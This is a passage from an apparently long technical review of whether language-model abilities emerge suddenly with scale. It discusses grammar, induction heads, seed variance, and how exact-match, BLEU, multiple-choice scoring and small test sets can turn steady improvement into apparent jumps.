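Neither BERT study shows whether grammar appears suddenly as models grow, because each used only one model size. The sudden change that Chen and colleagues found came from more training, not more parameters. BERT has about 110 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-3 model, so a network much smaller than the GPT-3 models whose arithmetic jumped can learn a great deal of English grammar. The 2021 study of verbs leaves the effect of model size open.

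Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, compared how well models of four sizes could identify who did what to whom, which depends on both grammar and meaning. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model had to mark "the dog". They first trained the models on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then froze the layers and trained only the word vectors and a simple output step to mark the answers. If this worked better than with untrained layers, the frozen layers must have learned something relevant from ordinary text.

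The scores below measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer, where 100 is a perfect match. The last column shows the scores when the researchers trained the whole model on the task.

| Parameters in the layers | Untrained layers | Layers trained on text, then frozen | Whole model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
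| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Even the smallest model had learned something about these roles, and the scores rose gradually over a 140-fold increase in size, with no sign of a threshold. But the largest model had relatively little training text for its size, so the table may understate the benefit of extra parameters. A score that gives partial credit could also hide a jump in the number of perfect answers.

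The best evidence that size matters for grammar comes from an experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. The rules differ on sentences such as "The dog that can swim will bark", where the correct rule moves "will" and the wrong one moves "can".

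The researchers trained 80 networks with three layers and 80 with six, then tested them on sentences on which the two rules give different answers. The three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 percent, which means they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they consistently followed the wrong rule. Extra layers seem to have helped the networks apply one rule reliably, whether or not it was the right one.

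Taken together, these studies give little reason to think that grammar needs a *large* model. Six layers is half the depth of BERT.

### How a model learns to copy

Copying is simpler than grammar, and researchers better understand what changes inside a model when it learns to copy. To continue a sequence such as A B … A, a model has to find the earlier A and predict the B that followed it. This is one hop in the letter strings that Sanford and colleagues studied. It normally takes two layers, with an attention head in each. The head that finds B is called an induction head.

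Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their models. According to Barez and colleagues, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text during the same period, while their overall loss showed only a small bump. Olsson and colleagues also changed the design of attention so that a single layer could do work that normally takes heads in two layers. One-layer models then gained this ability, which they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is good evidence that the heads cause the improvement. With the usual design of attention, the ability requires a minimum depth of only two layers.

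Baherwani and colleagues found that the Pythia models learned three other skills as abruptly as they had learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The skills were completing a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary. Again, the timing depended on the seed, and larger models learned sooner on average.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared a model's last saved copy that failed with the first that succeeded. Each attention head has a pattern of weights that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers inserted one head's pattern from the later copy into the earlier copy and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 that helped most.

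Inserting all 16 patterns together gave the earlier copy of the model most of the later copy's ability. On the number sequence, two of the heads spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier copy but followed the two steps of copying in the later one. In the sentence about John and Mary, one head's attention shifted from the wrong name to the right one between the two copies.

This shows only that, at that point in training, the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The two copies were usually 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000, so the earlier model was already close to learning the skill. The same patterns might do little for a model much earlier in training, whose other parameters could not yet use them. Baherwani and colleagues also chose simple tasks, tested most of them on a single example, and used models with at most 410 million parameters.

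A model can gain an ability suddenly even if some of its parts change gradually. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually became better at copying and together produced a sharp improvement.

### Why larger models may learn sooner

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to study why some attention patterns are hard to learn. In one, a network received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The arithmetic is easy once the network attends to the right three bits. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits one at a time, and the loss dropped suddenly with each one.

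When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. The researchers then adjusted its attention to favour the correct bits, and it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps. In another task, the network only had to attend to a few neighbouring cells, but finding them took longer as the input grew. With 512 cells, it made no progress unless the researchers guided its attention.

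Adding attention heads lowered the loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to find one. Adding layers helped less reliably. Networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the three-bit task that a single layer could solve, but extra layers helped on the second task when the network also had to identify which of many rules applied.

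This gives model size a different role from the one in Wei and colleagues' depth explanation. A small model may have enough layers for a skill but learn the right attention patterns too slowly to acquire it before training ends. But the larger Pythia models have both more heads and more layers, so the results on ordinary text can't show which makes them learn sooner.

### When runs of the same size disagree

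*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes a split between successful and unsuccessful runs among networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. The experiment used 200 random seeds at each model size.

The most common score rose sharply at a certain size. But the share of runs that scored above 20 percent and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. To check whether strict scoring had split the runs into two groups, the researchers also measured the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which gives credit for coming close. The runs still fell into two groups.

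This can produce a jump across model sizes. Suppose a run scores 100 if the model learns a skill and 0 if it does not, and the chance of learning it rises evenly with size. The table shows three model families, each with one run per size.

| Model size | Average over many runs | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
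| 4 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average rises in a straight line, but families A and B each jump from 0 to 100 at different sizes. With these chances, about 57 percent of families would show a single jump like this. About 41 percent would resemble family C, where a larger model fails at something a smaller one can do. Published curves that dip and recover may therefore reflect chance.

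The size at which a jump appears can also be a poor guide to how large a model needs to be. In the addition experiment, no one-layer network could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, so there was a real minimum. But most runs still failed at that size, so someone who trained only one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

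The researchers found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output step to random values, then continued its training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did 80 runs for each mixture. When 10 percent of the training data came from MMLU, some runs scored close to 0 because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25 percent or more. The loss on the questions also fell into separate groups. With the same mixture, a model three times as large scored around chance level or better in every run.

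This supports the idea that size makes success more likely, but the main difference between the two groups was whether they had learned the answer format. Scrambling part of a trained model also differs from training 80 models from the start.

Most of what a model learns varies much less between runs. The losses of the 80 Qwen runs on their training text formed a single group. *PolyPythias* (2025), which produced the extra Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used, found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Chance is therefore most likely to matter for particular skills, at sizes where models can only just learn them in the time available.

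GPT-3's jump in two-digit addition might be one of these cases. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 percent, which is neither a clear success nor a clear failure, but successful runs in the small addition experiment were often imperfect too. Testing this would require training several models at both 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, changing only the seed between runs of the same size.

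## How does scoring turn steady improvement into a jump?

Depth, memory and the learning of skills are explanations about the model, while the other two that Wei and colleagues offered are about how testers score its output. If a scoring rule gives almost no credit until an answer is nearly perfect, the score can jump even though the model is improving steadily.

### Exact match and edit distance

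Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only if all L tokens are right, which happens with probability pᴸ. On 20-token answers, a model that gets 90 percent of tokens right scores 12 percent, and one that gets 99 percent right scores 82 percent.

| Tokens right, % | Exact match, 5 tokens, % | Exact match, 20 tokens, % | Average number wrong out of 20 |
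|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 70 | 16.8 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 80 | 32.8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 90 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 2 |
| 95 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 1 |
| 99 | 95.1 | 81.8 | 0.2 |

The score on 20-token answers stays close to zero while the model's errors fall from 10 per answer to 4. It then rises 70 points as the errors fall from 2 to 0.2.

The last column is roughly the edit distance, the fewest tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the target. If each digit is a token and a model writes 821 instead of 4821, the edit distance is 1, even though no digit is in the right place. When all the errors are replacements, the average edit distance is about L(1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

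Edit distance measures how similar two strings are, so it can be a poor guide to how well a model calculates. Turning 4999 into 5000 takes four replacements, but turning 9821 into 4821 takes only one.

### Adding model size

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, connected these scores to the number of parameters, N. They assumed that the loss per token follows a power law:

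loss = (N/c)^(−a)

Here a is a positive constant that sets how fast the loss falls, and c is the model size at which the loss equals 1. Since the loss is −ln p, the probability of getting a token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^(−a)). Raising this to the power L gives the exact-match score:

accuracy = exp(−L(N/c)^(−a))

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration, but their argument works for any loss that falls smoothly. The table shows an example with c = 100 million and a = 0.5.

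| Parameters | Tokens right, % | Exact match, 5 tokens, % | Exact match, 20 tokens, % | Edit distance, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 36.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 1 billion | 72.9 | 20.6 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| 10 billion | 90.5 | 60.7 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 billion | 96.9 | 85.4 | 53.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 trillion | 99.0 | 95.1 | 81.9 | 0.2 |

The first tenfold increase in model size removes more than half of the errors in a 20-token answer but adds only 0.2 points to the exact-match score.

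### How sharp can this make a curve?

Some algebra that goes beyond the paper shows that multiplying N by L^(1/a) in the formula exactly cancels the effect of L. With a = 0.5, a model therefore needs 400 times as many parameters to score as well on 20-token answers as on single tokens. Longer answers shift the whole curve towards larger models, but do not make it steeper when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

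Longer answers can still make a jump visible. In the example, the score on single tokens passes 10 percent at about 19 million parameters, and the score on 20-token answers does so at about 7.5 billion. A chart that starts at 100 million parameters would show only the upper part of the single-token curve, but both the flat stretch and the rise of the 20-token curve.

How steeply the score rises depends only on the exponent a. For the score to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the total loss on the answer has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 22. N must therefore grow by 1.34/a powers of ten, which is 22-fold if a is 1 and about 480-fold if a is 0.5. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for ordinary text, which would stretch the rise over 16 powers of ten, while the GPT-3 family covers about three.

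A sharp jump therefore also requires fast improvement on the task itself. Exact match can hide the early part of that improvement, but it can't make the model improve faster.

The GPT-3 addition scores give a rough test of the formula, in which −ln(accuracy) is the total loss on the answer. Any two scores are therefore enough to calculate a, whatever the answer's length. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 percent at 13 billion parameters to 80 percent at 175 billion, which implies that a is about 0.93. The same curve predicts a score of about 0.002 percent at 2.7 billion parameters, which fits the reported result of less than 1 percent. Strict scoring could turn a smoothly falling loss into that jump, provided the loss on addition fell far faster than the loss on ordinary text.

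Two-digit addition doesn't fit a single power law. Between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, the score rises from 8.9 to 11.9 percent, so a is about 0.14. Between 6.7 and 13 billion, it rises to 55.5 percent, so a is about 1.9. Either the models' progress really sped up, or the difference is partly chance, since there was only one training run per size.

### BLEU

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 to evaluate machine translation, gives partial credit for generated text. Wei and colleagues also report a jump on a task scored with BLEU, in which models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling.

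The score compares the model's output with a reference text. It starts with the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, m₁, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, giving m₂, m₃ and m₄. A sequence earns credit at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so a model can't gain by repeating "the". The full formula is

BLEU = B × (m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄)^(1/4)

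B is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is now the length of the output.

For example, suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the red mat today" and the model writes "the cat sat on the blue mat today":

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Also in the reference |
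|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 |

The score is (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4), or about 0.59. Exact match would give 0.

If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, a sequence of n words is right with probability pⁿ. Ignoring the length penalty and accidental matches elsewhere in the text, BLEU is then about (p × p² × p³ × p⁴)^(1/4) = p^2.5, which makes it as strict as exact match on a 2.5-word answer. At p = 0.9, BLEU is about 0.77, while exact match on a 20-word answer is about 0.12. Under the power-law model, the BLEU curve has the same shape as the exact-match curves when model size is on a logarithmic axis, but it rises at smaller sizes.

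This approximation assumes that the tester adds up the matches from many answers before calculating the four shares. If the tester scores each sentence separately, a sentence with no matching four-word sequence gets zero, because m₄ = 0 makes the whole product zero. "The cat sat by the red rug today" has six of the eight words right but would score zero. At p = 0.5, about 52 percent of 20-word answers contain no run of four correct words. Many testers avoid this by adding a small amount to the counts, which is called smoothing. Without smoothing, a score meant to give partial credit can still have a threshold.

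### When errors cluster

The pᴸ rule assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. A model that gets 90 percent of tokens right averages two errors per 20-token answer, and the rule predicts that 12 percent of its answers will match exactly. But the exact-match score would be 0 if every answer contained two errors, and 90 percent if one answer in ten was completely wrong and the rest were perfect. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict the score, which also depends on how the errors are spread across answers.

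Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use a similar point to challenge the claim that language models are bound to fail at long outputs. They argue that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, while the others become easier to predict as text accumulates. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is roughly

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. With a uniform error rate of 1 percent, a 1,000-token output would be flawless about 0.004 percent of the time. With 10 key tokens that each have a 5 percent error rate, and no errors elsewhere, the figure would be 60 percent.

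Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other findings, and nobody has measured all its quantities together on one benchmark. The model also suits scoring that allows harmless slips, such as a synonym. Under exact match, any token that differs from the reference makes the whole answer wrong, so every token is a key token.

### Marking only the final answer

The same arithmetic applies to steps of reasoning. If a model gets each step right with probability p and any error ruins the result, it solves a problem of t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest problem that a model can solve with a given success rate s:

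H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999.

| Steps right, % | Steps completed half the time | Score on 10-step problems, % | Score on 100-step problems, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7 | 34.9 | 0.003 |
| 99 | 69 | 90.4 | 36.6 |
| 99.9 | 693 | 99.0 | 90.5 |
| 99.99 | 6,931 | 99.9 | 99.0 |

When p is close to 1, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. Improving p from 99 to 99.5 percent does this, but would hardly show on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down while models become able to do much longer tasks. For H to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, p has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in p than the last.

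All-or-nothing scoring is fair if one wrong step makes the answer useless. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* uses this point to argue that not all jumps are illusions. Many real tasks require a long series of correct steps, and people may not know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it. On this view, the jump is a real change in what the model can be used for, even if the model has improved gradually at each step.

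### Does each step carry the same risk?

Sinha and colleagues tested how models cope with long tasks by using one in which each step is trivial. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word and must add its number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted more turns, although their first-turn accuracy had little room to improve.

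The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more errors at turn 100, and a larger share of wrong answers led to more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still did worse after one containing errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

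This second effect can't lower a score that counts any mistake as failure, because the model has already failed by the time it sees its first error. It matters for tasks where the model can still recover from a mistake.

The steps also involved more than one skill. The same models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly, but had more trouble keeping a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a similar weakness. In a long task with blocks of extra text inserted, models lost track of a written counter much more often than they made mistakes in processing the current item.

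In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words, given in a single message, that models could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900, so both would look perfect on an ordinary test of single additions.

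For longer and more varied work, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. The time horizon would then be like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and a system would complete 80 percent of tasks that were about a third as long.

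By 2026, Ord had concluded that the risk of an error at each step probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern, even if the risk within each task stays constant. Suppose half of the tasks have an error rate of 10 percent per step and the other half 0.1 percent. The average error rate on the first step is about 5 percent. After 50 steps, nearly all the attempts that haven't yet failed are on the easier tasks, so the average falls to about 0.15 percent.

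Such differences also soften jumps, just as a mixture of common and rare facts does on a test of knowledge.

### What if the model corrects itself?

A model that corrects some of its errors can score higher than pᵗ. If it fixes a share r of them before they affect the result, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At p = 0.99, fixing half of the errors raises the length of task it completes half the time from 69 steps to 138. If larger models made fewer errors and fixed a larger share of them, the two improvements would multiply, and the score would rise more steeply with size.

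*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models are unreliable at correcting their own errors without outside feedback, and that trying can even lower their accuracy. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 got 66 percent of answers right and corrected 26.8 percent of its errors, while the strongest model got 94 percent right but corrected only 16.7 percent of its errors. At those rates, and if the models never changed a right answer to a wrong one, correction would lengthen the tasks they could complete by only 37 percent for GPT-3.5 and 20 percent for the strongest model.

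Telling models to recheck the running total had mixed results in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation. Qwen3 models that already reasoned before answering barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Outside feedback works better. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), coding systems that received feedback on one attempt completed more of the required changes on the next, though the gains shrank with each round. The systems also risked breaking code that already worked. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 85 percent of the checks on existing code after its second attempt, but 80 percent after its third.

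### Multiple choice

A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so compounding errors cannot explain a jump in multiple-choice scores. The tester usually counts the option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The margin is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. The score is 1 if the margin is positive and 0 if it is negative.

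*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four options where the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one. The model scores 1 if it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the wrong options, but 0 if it puts all of it on one of them.

The Brier score is a smooth alternative. For each option, the tester takes the difference between the model's probability and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better. A perfect answer scores 0, an even spread over four options scores 0.75, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2.

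The table shows results for one question given to three imaginary models. The second column shows the probability each model assigns to the correct option, out of everything it could write next. The tester then rescales the probabilities of the four options so that they add up to 100 percent.

| Model | Correct option, before rescaling, % | Correct option, rescaled, % | Best wrong option, rescaled, % | Other two options, rescaled, % | Accuracy | Brier score |
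|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 each | 0 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 18 | 30 | 40 | 15 each | 0 | 0.70 |
| Large | 36 | 40 | 30 | 15 each | 1 | 0.50 |

The Brier score improves at both steps, but accuracy changes only at the second. Windows on Theory compares this kind of threshold to a hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

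Accuracy on a whole test is the share of questions with a positive margin, so it jumps only if the margins on many questions become positive at about the same model size.

The flat stretch may also have a cause other than a threshold. On three multiple-choice tasks with jumps, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers at first improved together as models grew. They moved apart only around the size at which accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues attribute the shared improvement to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. An average of log-probabilities depends heavily on the probabilities closest to zero, so it can improve when those probabilities rise, even if the model is no better at choosing between the options. Here, a falling loss on the correct answer is weak evidence of hidden progress. The Brier score has a similar weakness.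 With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option the same probability scores a better 0.75, although neither identifies the correct option better than chance.

Written answers can involve the same kind of threshold. The formula from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo treats p as the model's probability for the correct token, which is right if the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many testers instead have it always pick the most probable token. Suppose the correct digit has a probability of 0.4 at each of five positions and no other digit has more than 0.3. Random picking produces the right number about 1 percent of the time, while always picking the most probable digit produces it every time. When the program always picks the most probable token, p in the pᴸ rule must be the share of positions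 where the correct token is the most probable, and that share can rise suddenly.

### Small tests hide small abilities

A test with 100 questions can't record a score between 0 and 1 percent. If a model's true success rate is 0.1 percent, it has a 90 percent chance of getting every question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution, the smallest difference it can detect, as one divided by the number of questions.

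The next table shows the chance that a model gets no correct answers at all.

| True success rate, % | No correct answers out of 100, % | No correct answers out of 10,000, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.1 | 90.5 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 | 36.6 | practically 0 |
| 10 | less than 0.01 | practically 0 |

If these were five models in order of size, each would be ten times as likely to succeed as the one before. On the small test, the first three would probably all score zero. Strict scoring makes this problem worse by producing very low success rates. A model that gets 70 percent of tokens right completes a 20-token answer about once in 1,250 attempts, so a tester would need roughly 3,750 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

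Testing a small model on more questions can show that its ability is above zero, but it doesn't make the ability useful. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100 percent, a score of 0.1 percent would still look like zero. The growth becomes visible only if the vertical axis is logarithmic too.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a method called PassUntil for measuring very low success rates. The tester keeps generating answers to each question until one or two are correct, rather than stopping after a fixed number, then estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. A rate of 0.1 percent would take about 1,000 attempts per success. An estimate from a single success is very uncertain, but averaging over many questions reduces the uncertainty.

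PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options will soon be right by luck. Small gains above chance are also hard to detect on these tests. On 100 questions with four options, a guesser's score typically varies by about 4 points either side of 25 percent. A test needs about 7,500 questions before a one-point gain equals two standard errors. One of the multiple-choice tasks on which Wei and colleagues found a jump had 32 questions about logical arguments.

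## Do jumps disappear when the scoring changes?

Strict scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump, but that doesn't prove it caused the jumps researchers have reported. One way to check is to rescore the same model answers more leniently. If the scoring alone caused a jump, the jump should disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in their 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?"

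### GPT-3's arithmetic, marked again

Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models that OpenAI made available to the public in March 2023 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and each prompt included two solved examples. The researchers predicted that the jump would disappear when they replaced exact match with edit distance, and that a larger set of questions would show that the small models' accuracy was above zero. They also expected each extra digit in the answer to reduce accuracy by about the same factor, and edit distance to grow roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

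The results matched all these predictions, at least by eye. On answers of four or five digits, exact match stayed low and then rose steeply as the models grew. The same answers improved steadily when measured by edit distance. With the extra questions, every model beat chance on both tasks. But a model can beat chance and still get almost every addition wrong, because a random four-digit number matches a given four-digit answer only once in 9,000 attempts.

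Four models are also very few for judging whether a curve is smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and most of the rise in accuracy comes between those two models. Berti and colleagues add that the edit-distance curves are irregular for some answer lengths, and that no statistical test supports the claimed match with the mathematical model. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the retest's chart, because it makes a rise from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent look small. The retest does show that the small models had made some progress, but the later rise is still not gradual.

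Edit distance can also make a sudden change in how a model calculates look gradual. Suppose a model adds each column correctly but ignores every carry. It would answer 4237 + 5487 with 9614 instead of 9724, an edit distance of 2. On random four-digit sums, it would get about 17 percent exactly right and average about 1.5 wrong digits per answer. If the next larger model had learned to carry, exact match would jump from 17 to 100 percent, while edit distance would fall only from 1.5 to 0. A model that wrote random digits would have an edit distance of about 4, so the fall from 1.5 to 0 would look like the smaller part of a steady improvement. GPT-3's errors included missed carries, but nobody has shown that its larger versions learned to carry suddenly.

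### Which scores show jumps in BIG-Bench?

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so they used the published results of BIG-Bench. They argued that jumps should appear under every reasonable score if they come from the models, but only under certain scores if they come from the scoring.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses a formula from the BIG-Bench team to find jumps automatically. The formula divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a model family by the median change from one model size to the next. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the range is 85 points and the changes are 5, 10 and 70 points. The median change is 10, so the result is 85/10 = 8.5. BIG-Bench tasks use 39 preferred scoring methods, and at most five of them showed signs of a jump.

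Berti and colleagues put the cut-off for a jump at 100, but they consider this too strict and suggest that values above 20 might also count. Small fluctuations greatly affect the formula's result. If five models score 25, 25.5, 24.5, 25.2 and 70 percent, most people would see a jump, but the formula gives only about 53.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also used hand-made labels. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks with jumps. The jumps appeared under only four of the 39 scores, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 percent of them.

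That figure is hard to interpret because Schaeffer and colleagues did not report how often BIG-Bench uses those two scores. If nine in ten tasks used them, about nine in ten jumps would appear under them even if the scoring made no difference. The table shows how much more common jumps would be under those two scores than under the others, depending on the share of tasks that use them.

| Cases that use the two scores, % | Frequency of jumps, compared with other scores |
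|---|---|
| 50 | 11.5 times as high |
| 70 | 4.9 times as high |
| 80 | 2.9 times as high |
| 90 | 1.3 times as high |
| 92 | the same |

Judging by their names, many of the 39 scores apply to only a few tasks. Five concern gender bias or stereotypes, which are not abilities. Four are named for some kind of accuracy, but at least two of those showed no jumps, perhaps because few tasks use them. So the finding that 34 scores showed no jumps is weaker evidence than it appears.

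The hand-made labels also can't show whether a task would jump under a different score. Wei's list names the task and the model but not the score, so each task counts once, under its preferred score. Wei and colleagues looked for results that stayed near chance before rising, which is hard to do with a score that has no obvious chance level, such as log-likelihood.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the score on the same tasks. They used LaMDA because its outputs were available through BIG-Bench. When they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA had jumped, the jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, however, the test covered only three tasks, and one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown a jump under the original score either. The Brier score can also improve through lower confidence alone, so LaMDA may not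 have been getting steadily better at choosing the right answers.

A similar test on other models gave a different result. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions, at many points during training. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time, then rose gradually rather than jumping. The average probability of the correct option, a continuous score, followed the same pattern, so the long flat stretch and its definite end remained when the scoring changed. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues warn that this need not mean better answers.

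### Creating jumps in image models

Nobody had reported jumps in models that work with images. According to an article from HAI, Stanford's AI research institute, researchers in that field don't use the harsh scores that are common for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tried to create jumps in small image networks by scoring them more harshly.

| Network | Score that improves smoothly | Score that jumps |
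|---|---|---|
| Compresses photographs and rebuilds them | Average squared error | Share of photographs with an error below a fixed limit |
| Identifies handwritten characters | Share of characters identified correctly | Share of sequences with every character correct |
| Reads handwritten digits | Share of digits read correctly | Share of groups with every digit correct |

In each case, the harsh score produced a curve that resembled a published jump in a language model. The networks had only about ten thousand to a few million parameters, and the jump in the curve didn't require any sudden change inside them.

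These experiments show that a jump on a chart doesn't prove that a model changed suddenly. Scoring could have caused the jumps in GPT-3 and LaMDA, but the experiments don't establish that it did. Researchers can create a jump by choosing a harsh score, but they can also hide one by choosing a score that averages over many different skills, as the overall loss does.

### Jumps that remained under other scores

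Wei and colleagues had already tried other scores in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, three with written answers and three with multiple choice, and measured the loss on the correct answers. On all six, the loss was falling while the original scores were still at chance.

The loss did not fall at a steady rate, however, on the three written tasks, which were arithmetic, unscrambling words and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Each loss curve had what Wei and colleagues call an "elbow" at the model size where the score jumped. A steadily falling loss can produce a jump in exact match, but a bend in the loss means that the improvement itself changed pace. This is a problem for the view that scoring explains everything.

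More training data, as well as model size, may have caused part of the bend. The LaMDA models with 1.1 to 29 billion parameters were all trained on between 132 and 142 billion tokens. The next model, with 69 billion parameters, was trained on 292 billion tokens, and the largest on 674 billion. The scores began to rise just where the amount of training data more than doubled.

Wei and colleagues also scored three tasks with written answers using every metric that BIG-Bench provided for them. These included BLEU; ROUGE, which also counts words shared with a reference text; and BLEURT, which uses a trained network to rate how similar two texts are. Performance on all three tasks jumped under every metric, so Wei and colleagues concluded that exact match could not fully explain the jumps.

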